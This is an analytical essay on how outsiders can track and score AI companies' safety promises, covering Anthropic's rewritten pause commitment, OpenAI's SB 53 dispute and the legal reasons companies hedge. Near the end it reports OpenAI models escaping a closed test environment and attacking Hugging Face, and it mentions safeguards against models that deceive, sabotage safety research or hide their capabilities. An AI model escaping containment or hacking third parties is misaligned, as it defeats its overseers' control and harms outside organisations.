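Anthropic itself reached every verdict in the table, but there are some reasons to trust them. The company disclosed the missing physical security and the limited testing, which it could have left out. All its full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap, so many people could notice a false claim.

But Anthropic's assessments of its own work have needed correcting elsewhere. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February Risk Report on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the original report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February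 from "very low" to "low". The February report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on the company's models. The correction counts in favour of Anthropic's candour, but outsiders could not have found the error from the February report.

Anthropic may revisit the roadmap's verdicts in later Risk Reports. In its first *Risk Report* (2026), it wrote that future editions would cover progress on reducing risks since the previous edition. Anthropic would still be assessing itself unless someone outside the company reviewed the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August edition, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

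### Sixteen companies and the White House

Outsiders have also judged promises without waiting for companies to report on them. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using what they had published by the end of 2024.

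OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), and Apple lowest, with four (13.3%). The average is 53% in the preprint's abstract and 54% in Wang and colleagues' published version, but the company scores they list average 52.5%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where eleven scored zero. The average for that commitment is 17% in the abstracts and 22.9% in the body of the paper, but the individual scores support the lower figure.

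A company got a point only if the researchers found public documents showing that it had done what the indicator described. Companies therefore got no credit for work they didn't disclose, even though only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. The 17% for weight security measures disclosure, and actual security could be much better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have good reasons not to describe their defences to potential thieves, but point out that at least one company met each of the three security indicators from public evidence, so the others could probably disclose more.

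The method can also be too generous. The average score for watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-generated content was 92.2%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks. The eight companies that did make them averaged 83.9%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

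Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but it is moderate once chance is accounted for. About half of the final scores were positive, so two people scoring at random at that rate would agree about half the time, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.5. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to the wording of the commitments. For example, companies committed to "advancing privacy", but the White House didn't specify what would count.

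The commitments also had no reporting schedule. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, describing what they did for each one and what they changed as a result. Without a record of earlier practice, a high score can't show that a promise had any effect, because the company may already have been doing the same things.

### Three shorter cases

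The Seoul signatories had to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Ten of the original sixteen appear in METR's list of frameworks published by December 2025. The other six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some may have published documents that METR didn't count as frameworks. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

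xAI is a harder case because it published a draft in time. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes that the draft consisted largely of placeholders, and counts the fuller version of August 2025 as six months late. A ledger that asked only whether xAI had published a document by the deadline would record the promise as kept.

OpenAI's pledge on computing power had a number and a period, but it was still hard to check. In July 2023, the company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to making superintelligent AI safe. This could mean 20% in each of the four years or 20% in total over all four. Outsiders didn't know how much compute OpenAI had secured, so they couldn't work out what either reading required. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the research. Fortune reported that month,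 citing unnamed sources, that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that the company's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a figure since. The four years end in July 2027, so it is safer to describe the pledge as "reportedly not on course" than as "missed".

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one on 20 August, about six weeks later. People who used the model before then could not read about its risks in the card first. If xAI's promise to share test results meant sharing them at release, xAI kept it late. If the promise had no deadline, the August card may have satisfied it, and xAI could have waited much longer without clearly breaking the promise.

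### What a date can settle

The dates in Anthropic's roadmap make its delays easy to see. Without them, outsiders would not have known that phase 1 of the secure environment, due in May, took four and a half months longer than planned, or that the company announced it was retiring the alignment goal 18 days after that goal's October deadline. A date also gives outsiders a reason to ask about a goal on a particular day, even if the company has announced nothing.

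Outsiders can't judge the quality of finished work from whether it met its deadline. Of the seven closed entries in the table, the public can read the promised work in full only for the policy proposals. For most of the others, outsiders know when Anthropic considered the work done, but have only its description of what it did. Deadlines may make this problem worse, because a company that is running late can leave out the slowest part and still announce that it finished on time. Anthropic left out physical security and attributed this to other priorities. There is no evidence that it did so to meet the deadline, but a record of dates alone would not have shown the omission.

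## What happens when promises are reworded or disputed

A missed date is easy to see in a ledger, but a promise is harder to judge if the company reworded it before it fell due, or if the company and its critics interpret it differently. Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have all reworded safety promises. OpenAI has twice faced claims that it ignored its own rules, and both disputes were largely about what those rules meant.

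### Comparing two editions line by line

The quickest way to find changes is a redline, a copy that marks every insertion and deletion. On its policy page, Anthropic offers redlines for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but not for version 3.0, which it calls "a comprehensive rewrite". A redline of a rewrite would mark nearly every line, so the coder has to match promises by subject instead:

- Pair each promise in the old edition with the promise in the new one that covers the same act. Search the whole document, because the company may have moved it to a footnote or a list of recommendations.
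- List the promises left without a partner. These are deletions or additions.
- Score both halves of each pair on the code sheet and note which scores changed.
- For each changed pair, think of something the company could do that would break one wording but not the other.

Conduct that one wording of a promise allows and the other forbids shows what freedom the company gained or gave up by changing it. If nobody can think of any such conduct, the edit is probably only stylistic.

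| Company and editions | Earlier wording | Later wording | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | AI progress at "2x" the 2020–2024 rate | AI progress faster than "historical rates" | The threshold loses its number and its baseline |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | "will be updated" | "may be updated" | Never updating no longer breaks the promise |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | "would" | "may" | Doing nothing no longer breaks the promise |
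| Anthropic, 3.0 to 3.4 | Unredacted Risk Reports go to all staff with regular clearance | They go to at least 200 employees | The promise gains a number but covers fewer people |
| Anthropic, 3.0 to 3.4 | AI that can "significantly help" skilled teams make novel chemical or biological weapons | AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | The threshold becomes clearer but narrower |

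Google DeepMind's "2x" was part of a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Suppose an index of AI capabilities rose by 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024, by 16 points the next year and by 18 the year after. The old threshold would be 20 points a year, twice the 2020–2024 rate, which neither later year reaches. Under the new wording, whether the threshold has been crossed depends on which years count as history. Growth of 18 points is 80% faster than the 2020–2024 rate but only 12.5% faster than the year before. If the baseline includes recent years, it rises along with progress, and a steady acceleration might never look unusual. Outsiders can no longer work out for themselves whether the threshold has been crossed, though the new wording isn't necessarily weaker, since a cautious reader might consider it crossed sooner.

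A change from "will be updated" to "may be updated" is easier to judge. The verb's score on the code sheet falls from 2 to 0. The old wording gave no date, so it was already hard to enforce, but a company that never updated its framework would eventually have broken it.

xAI's edit needs more care because the February text was a draft. In a draft, "would" could mean "will, once we adopt this" or "will, if the condition is met". Either way, a company that did nothing when the time came would have gone back on its word, whereas "may" lets it do nothing. But xAI had not yet adopted the stronger wording. The ledger should therefore say that xAI adopted a weaker promise than it had drafted, not that it withdrew a promise in force.

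Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes the company's threshold for automated research more exact. The baseline is the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Anthropic also explains that doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, AI training scales up 9 times, so a year at double the rate would scale it up 9 × 9, or 81 times.

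But the same edition narrows the threshold. Anthropic will not consider it crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research while other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. It reasons that a constant trend may well continue rather than accelerate.

The weapons threshold changed in a similar way. In May 2026, Anthropic replaced "significantly help" with a test of whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading the specialist. It specified millions of dollars in funding and a pool of perhaps hundreds of such specialists. A model that halved the time a skilled team needed without being able to replace the specialist would arguably have met the old definition but not the new one. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about. That may be true, but a coder should still record that the trigger became narrower.

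Companies often call such edits clarifications. In July, for example, Anthropic said it had "clarified" its roadmap goal of updating the public version of Claude's Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. The 90 days now start when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new text, so it can publish later if training takes a long time. Comparing what each wording permits is more reliable than accepting the company's label.

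A comparison covers only two editions, so a reader who wants to know what Google DeepMind or xAI promises today would have to repeat it with the latest edition.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known rewording concerns Anthropic's promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that represents their own views. In the first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The only exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it.

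In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover ordinary competition. As worded in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the exception applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards in that case, because its models would add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

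This escape clause was in a footnote on page 13. In the opening summary, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had measures to keep the risks acceptable.

The body of the 2025 policy explained how a pause would work. Some models needed protections called ASL-3, designed to resist misuse and theft by attackers who don't work for a state. If Anthropic couldn't apply these at once, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those weren't possible either, the company would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. Meanwhile, Anthropic would compare any new model in training with the one that needed protection. If the new model was at least as capable, the company would pause training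 until it had put the ASL-3 security measures in place and established that they were sufficient for the model. It could resume training before the safeguards against misuse were in place.

These rules were fairly exact for ASL-3, but Anthropic had those protections in place before it rewrote the policy in 2026. By then the promise mattered mostly for the next level, ASL-4, which the company had not fully defined. It had promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Until it described the ASL-4 safeguards, outsiders couldn't know what would have to be ready to avoid a pause.

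Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the general promise. In its place, Anthropic committed to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one able to automate AI research:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
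- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic worried about this case when it argued that pausing alone could let less careful developers set the pace, and it is the case in which the old promise would have hurt the company most. Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

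In April, version 3.1 added a reminder that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought that was appropriate. In version 3.4, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the two commitments don't cover. The table shows how each successive promise scores on the code sheet.

| Promise in short form | Act | Time | Test | Evidence | Verb | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
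| Version 2.2: pause training until ASL-3 security is in place | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Version 3.0: delay while clearly ahead and without a strong safety argument | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Version 3.4: "strongly consider pausing" in other cases | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |

Version 2.2 scores 1 for evidence because Anthropic promised to notify a US government body when a model needed more than its basic protections. Version 3.0 also scores 1 for evidence because Anthropic promised to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it had crossed its thresholds. The statement in version 3.4 scores 0 for the test because Anthropic could satisfy it by holding a single meeting about pausing.

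Versions 2.2 and 3.0 score almost the same, although Anthropic gave up a great deal between them. This is because the code sheet measures how definite a promise is, not how many situations it covers. A coder comparing editions therefore needs to note the situations in which each conditional promise would apply.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let the pause commitment appear more binding than it was. They agree that many people seem to have read it as binding and that the company didn't correct them. But they argue that the exit made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, and they had already thought the company was unlikely to pause.

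Anthropic's own documents give the critics considerable support. The changelog for October 2024 describes the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models unless" the company had adequate safeguards. That edition widened the exit, but its list of notable changes doesn't mention this. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that its previous policy had committed it to reducing risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The critics had understood the promise the same way, and that reading is hard to reconcile with a footnote that let the company respond to what other developers did.

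The footnote also doesn't fully explain the removal. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards only when a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In February 2026, Anthropic said the situation that worried it, in which one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen". Anthropic changed the policy without claiming to use the footnote's exception. The policy's rules allowed changes if the board approved them and the company had consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

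The promise is therefore better described in the ledger as "dropped" than "broken". Williams and Freund don't point to any model that Anthropic trained or released when the old policy would have required a pause. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic accepted credit for a firm promise while keeping two ways to avoid it, the footnote and the power to amend the policy. Readers could have found both, but the opening summary gave them little reason to look.

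The timing adds to the critics' case, because Anthropic dropped a commitment that was close to applying. Under version 2.2, if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks from AI pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said its Claude Opus 4.6 model didn't cross this threshold but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the commitment to explain. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was avoiding the work, and it had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered some of the same ground.

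Williams and Freund defend the change mainly because they see it as more candid. They were initially rather negative about version 3.0, but became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and rely on the exit, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option because a commitment that a company won't follow can mislead the public.

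This is a good argument against keeping a promise that the company expects to abandon, but it has two weaknesses. The temptation to play down added risk didn't disappear with the promise. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may still go ahead partly because competitors' models pose similar dangers, though its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report if that reasoning plays a major role. Anthropic also had options between a general promise to pause and the narrow commitments that replaced it. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

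They also concede that the old promise had value even if Anthropic was unlikely to keep it. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny, while a pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. They doubt that a Risk Report describing an unacceptable risk would cause the same reaction if it also justified the release. They warn that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

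### A delay without a promise

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay that its policy didn't appear to require. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

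Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision to postpone the start of training for six weeks. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a promise that obliges it to. But it is a smaller step than halting work on a model already known to be dangerous, which was the purpose of the old promise. Anthropic also decides when to resume, since the condition is that the company itself be satisfied.

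Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's actions as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalizes them, a coder should record them as conduct, not as commitments. In one of these steps, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Outsiders can compare those figures, but Anthropic can end its trial whenever it chooses.

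The essay also includes a new promise to stop. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promised act is clear, and "would" is fairly firm. But the promise depends on a change in what the company believes, so outsiders could not tell when it applied.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53

Until recently, a company that misread or ignored its own safety framework risked little more than criticism. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a dispute over whether a company followed its framework can become a legal one. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explains that large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid misleading statements about whether they comply. The framework must cover catastrophic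 risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

The companies still write the rules themselves and can change them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, says the law's minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Under the law, a promise's legal status may also depend on which document it is in. Anthropic, for example, has a compliance framework for its legal duties and a separate scaling policy that it calls voluntary.

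In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model has High capability in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. It might do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the search for useful vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them.

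GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in this area when it launched. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. But it was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main cybersecurity tests:

- hacking puzzles written for professionals;
- known weaknesses in real web applications;
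- attacks of many steps on a simulated network.

OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability. It couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

The dispute was about which safeguards a High rating required. According to Nolan's summary, the framework requires special protections against misalignment for models with High cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project took the rating alone to require these protections, and said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when High cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

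The two readings differ only for models that are High in cybersecurity and lack long-range autonomy. OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex in that group. The company said the Midas Project's interpretation was wrong, but it called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model.

That admission weakens both positions, because if the wording is ambiguous, the Midas Project's reading may not be the only reasonable one, but OpenAI can't dismiss that reading as a plain mistake. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't accept that there was any ambiguity. He suggested that OpenAI was blaming the wording instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules beforehand. This criticism holds even if OpenAI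 had always intended its reading, because it published the clarification together with the model that benefited from it.

OpenAI's reading also left open whether GPT-5.3-Codex has long-range autonomy. The company said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests, confirmed by the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In the system card, OpenAI says that a technique called compaction lets GPT-5.3-Codex make "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". That may fall short of what the framework means by autonomy, but it makes OpenAI's finding harder for an outsider to accept without the test results.

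OpenAI also handled its doubts about the two abilities differently. It assumed High capability in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule it out, but on autonomy it concluded from imperfect tests that the model lacked the ability. The evidence on autonomy may have been stronger, but a rule requiring the same caution on both would have left less to dispute.

The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't comment on, or even confirm or deny, any potential or ongoing investigation. A ledger should record the outcome as "disputed", since the office's response doesn't support either side.

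Some authors decide in advance who will interpret unclear wording. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that if a passage was unintentionally ambiguous, it would follow the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive and aim to clarify the passage in the next update. This lets the company act when the wording is unclear, but it also lets the company interpret its own promises in its favour. Courts often do the opposite with contracts and interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it.

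### Whether OpenAI's models had reached "Critical"

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The question was then whether the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, describes two ways for a model to qualify in cybersecurity:

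- It can, without help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks that exploit them.
- It can devise and carry out an entirely new strategy for attacking a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Calvin thought the unreleased model had met the definition. Johnston agreed that "a plain reading" would support this, because the model had worked alone over a weekend, tried different approaches and combined several previously unknown flaws.

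But Johnston also thought the definition left room for dispute. It refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face would qualify. OpenAI might argue that a model also had to find the most serious kind, such as a flaw that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

That objection seems to apply only to the first route, since the second concerns the attack strategy. To decide whether the models qualified by the second route, an investigator would need to find out whether Hugging Face was well defended, whether the strategy was new, and how much information the models got from their instructions. The public could judge some of this from accounts of the attack, but OpenAI held the instructions and the full record of what the models did.

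When Fortune asked in July whether the models met the Critical standard, OpenAI didn't answer. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company would publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Investigating first was reasonable, but OpenAI had promised to halt if a model reached the threshold, and outsiders couldn't tell in the meantime whether that promise applied. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked.

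The promise was also unclear about when the halt would end. OpenAI said the halt would last until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards" good enough for the Critical level. Calvin took this to mean that the safeguards had to be in operation before development could continue. But "specified" literally requires only that OpenAI write down the standards before resuming. The difference could amount to months of work, and the clause would be clearer if it said "specified and implemented".

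In the July article, Nolan calls the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment, but in February he described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under California law. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI chose what to promise, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A model that met the Critical definition could therefore raise the question of whether OpenAI had complied with the law, as well as whether it had kept its promise.

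The July incident also changed the earlier argument about misalignment safeguards. In February, OpenAI had argued in its defence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the July incident reportedly operated independently for days, and OpenAI was already treating one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. If those reports were right, that model met both of the conditions OpenAI had set out in February, so the safeguards were required under either reading of the framework. That left the question of whether OpenAI had put them in place, which outsiders could not have settled without evidence from inside the company, even if the clause had been clearer.

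## Why company documents hedge

OpenAI could have avoided much of its dispute with the Midas Project by writing a clearer clause. Amazon's wording on encryption shows that companies can be exact, and there are at least five plausible reasons why they are vague elsewhere. Companies may not know what they will need to do, and a firm statement may expose them to lawsuits. A company that binds itself alone may fall behind its rivals. If crossing a threshold would hurt a company, it has a reason to deny crossing it. Finally, a company may want something different from what the public wants.

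Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is the fullest account from inside a company. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy. He writes in a personal capacity, but he is defending a change he spent about a year pushing for.

### Uncertainty

When Anthropic wrote its first scaling policy, language models were essentially chat programs. Within three years they could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. Anthropic says it deliberately left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more about the models that would need them. A company that specifies a safeguard too early may later have to either implement something useless or break its promise.

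Karnofsky describes a milder version of this problem. The promise of ASL-3 security led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks those limits are a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. He also warns that employees who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

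Companies are uncertain about the dangers as well as the safeguards. Anthropic's models pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

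Uncertainty doesn't fully explain the hedging. If it did, companies would make more exact promises as they learned more. Anthropic's policy partly fits this pattern, since its rules were detailed for ASL-3 and sparse for ASL-4, but Google DeepMind removed the number from its threshold for automated research in a later edition. Companies also often hedge on matters that don't depend on future technology, such as who decides on a release or when an auditor visits.

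Some of the difficulties were also foreseeable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that he had repeatedly told people Anthropic could not protect its models from state-backed hackers in time, and that the company's employees had dismissed this. Karnofsky had also thought such protection was unachievable if transformative AI came soon. He still thought it useful to start with agreement that the protection was desirable, and expected companies to "figure something out" later. The early security promises were therefore too ambitious partly because their supporters accepted a known risk of failure.

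### Legal exposure

Hedging leaves courts and regulators less to enforce. State AI law gives companies the most direct incentive to hedge, because under SB 53 California can fine a large developer for violating the developer's own framework. Replacing "will" with "may" in a clause can remove almost all of the duty it might otherwise create. Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Anthropic had made its roadmap goals non-binding to avoid violating SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, but he offered no evidence. Anthropic says it took the idea of public but non-binding targets partly from the transparency rules it had recommended to lawmakers.

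Consumer-protection law covers more kinds of statement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. In 2014, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had deceived users by promising their messages would disappear. Companies can also be sued over statements outside ordinary advertising. In 2002, California's Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed over Nike's public defence of working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and Nike settled the next year. A customer might similarly claim to have chosen an AI model because of its developer's safety promises.

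Investors who sue under securities law generally have to show that a statement was false or misleading when the company made it, so a company that sincerely promised a safeguard and later failed to build it hasn't necessarily committed fraud. But investors may argue that the company never meant to keep the promise or already knew it couldn't. Vague wording helps the company because US courts often dismiss claims about "puffery", meaning general praise or optimism that no reasonable investor would rely on. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by promoting an ethics code that its chief executive had violated, because the court regarded such codes as inherently aspirational.

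US law also rewards cautionary wording. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 includes a "safe harbour" that protects companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, including statements of their plans and objectives. A company can qualify by labelling a statement as forward-looking and adding "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the outcome; a general disclaimer is not enough. Even without these warnings, a claimant loses if they can't prove that the company actually knew the statement was false. The safe harbour doesn't protect false claims about the present, such as "We test every model before release."

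A promise with an exact date could still fall within the safe harbour if it comes with warnings about what might delay it. For example, a company could write: "We will complete the audit by 1 July 2027. We may miss this date if the auditor withdraws or a security incident occupies the same staff." The safe harbour therefore helps explain why companies add disclaimers, but the courts' treatment of puffery better explains why they leave out dates and tests.

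The safe harbour doesn't cover statements connected with an initial public offering (IPO). It is also limited to companies that were already subject to the reporting rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when they made the statement. Anthropic filed publicly for an IPO on 26 October 2026, and The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* gave 16 November as the reported launch date. The safe harbour therefore covers neither the filing nor the safety policies Anthropic published as a private company, before it had reporting duties. Once a company is listed and reporting to the SEC, its statements can qualify if they aren't connected with the offering.

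A company has good reason to include warnings in an IPO filing. Under a doctrine known as "bespeaks caution", courts may dismiss a claim if specific warnings kept an optimistic statement from misleading anyone. A materially false statement is also riskier in an IPO filing, because investors who buy shares in the offering can sue the company over it without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

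CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risk warnings take up nearly a third of the document and include possible lawsuits over harm caused by the company's models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also says it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, or that it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. But companies must disclose material risks when they go public, and Jay Ritter, an IPO expert, told CBS News that long lists of them are common. The filing therefore shows how companies write for investors, but it is weak evidence of why Anthropic hedges in its safety policy.

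Comparing listed and private companies doesn't support the legal explanation much either. Listed companies might be expected to write looser frameworks because they have far more shareholders who could sue. Of the twelve frameworks SaferAI scored, the six from listed companies or their subsidiaries had a median score of 18%, and the six from private companies had a median of 20%. That difference means little with so few companies, and the scores measure coverage as well as firmness.

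SB 53 cannot have caused the oldest hedges, because the Seoul signatories were already writing "as appropriate" in May 2024, well before California passed the law. Consumer-protection and securities law are much older, so they could have influenced the Seoul text. Lawyers' comments on drafts would be better evidence than timing, but companies rarely publish them.

### Competition

Anthropic argued in 2026 that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, the world could become less safe. The company that paused would lose influence over how the technology develops, along with some of its ability to do safety research. This is a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice leads to a result that they all like less than if they had all held back.

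The table gives an invented example with two companies. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to company A, and the second is its value to company B.

| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A proceeds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each gains one point by proceeding, whatever the other does, so both proceed and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. If A promised unconditionally to hold back, B would still proceed and A would get only 1. A could safely promise to hold back on the condition that B does too, provided each could check what the other was doing.

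Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Karnofsky thinks that description is too hopeful for the AI industry, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Suppose B doesn't believe the danger is serious and values joint restraint at 1 instead of 3. B would then prefer that both companies proceed, so A's conditional promise wouldn't persuade it to stop.

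He also expects that a pause by Anthropic alone would be politically ineffective at present. He thinks it would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money, and that a company that is ahead is more credible when it proposes that everyone slow down. He accepts that pausing alone may one day be right, but has very little confidence that he could define the circumstances well enough for a binding promise.

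Exit clauses are the best evidence for this explanation, because several refer directly to competitors. METR's original 2023 proposal suggested that a developer might continue if its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted other ways to prevent them. It would have to say openly that its own work was no longer safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds a similar position on slowing down in Anthropic's IPO filing. By his reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but its other proposals for slowing AI development have to apply across the industry.

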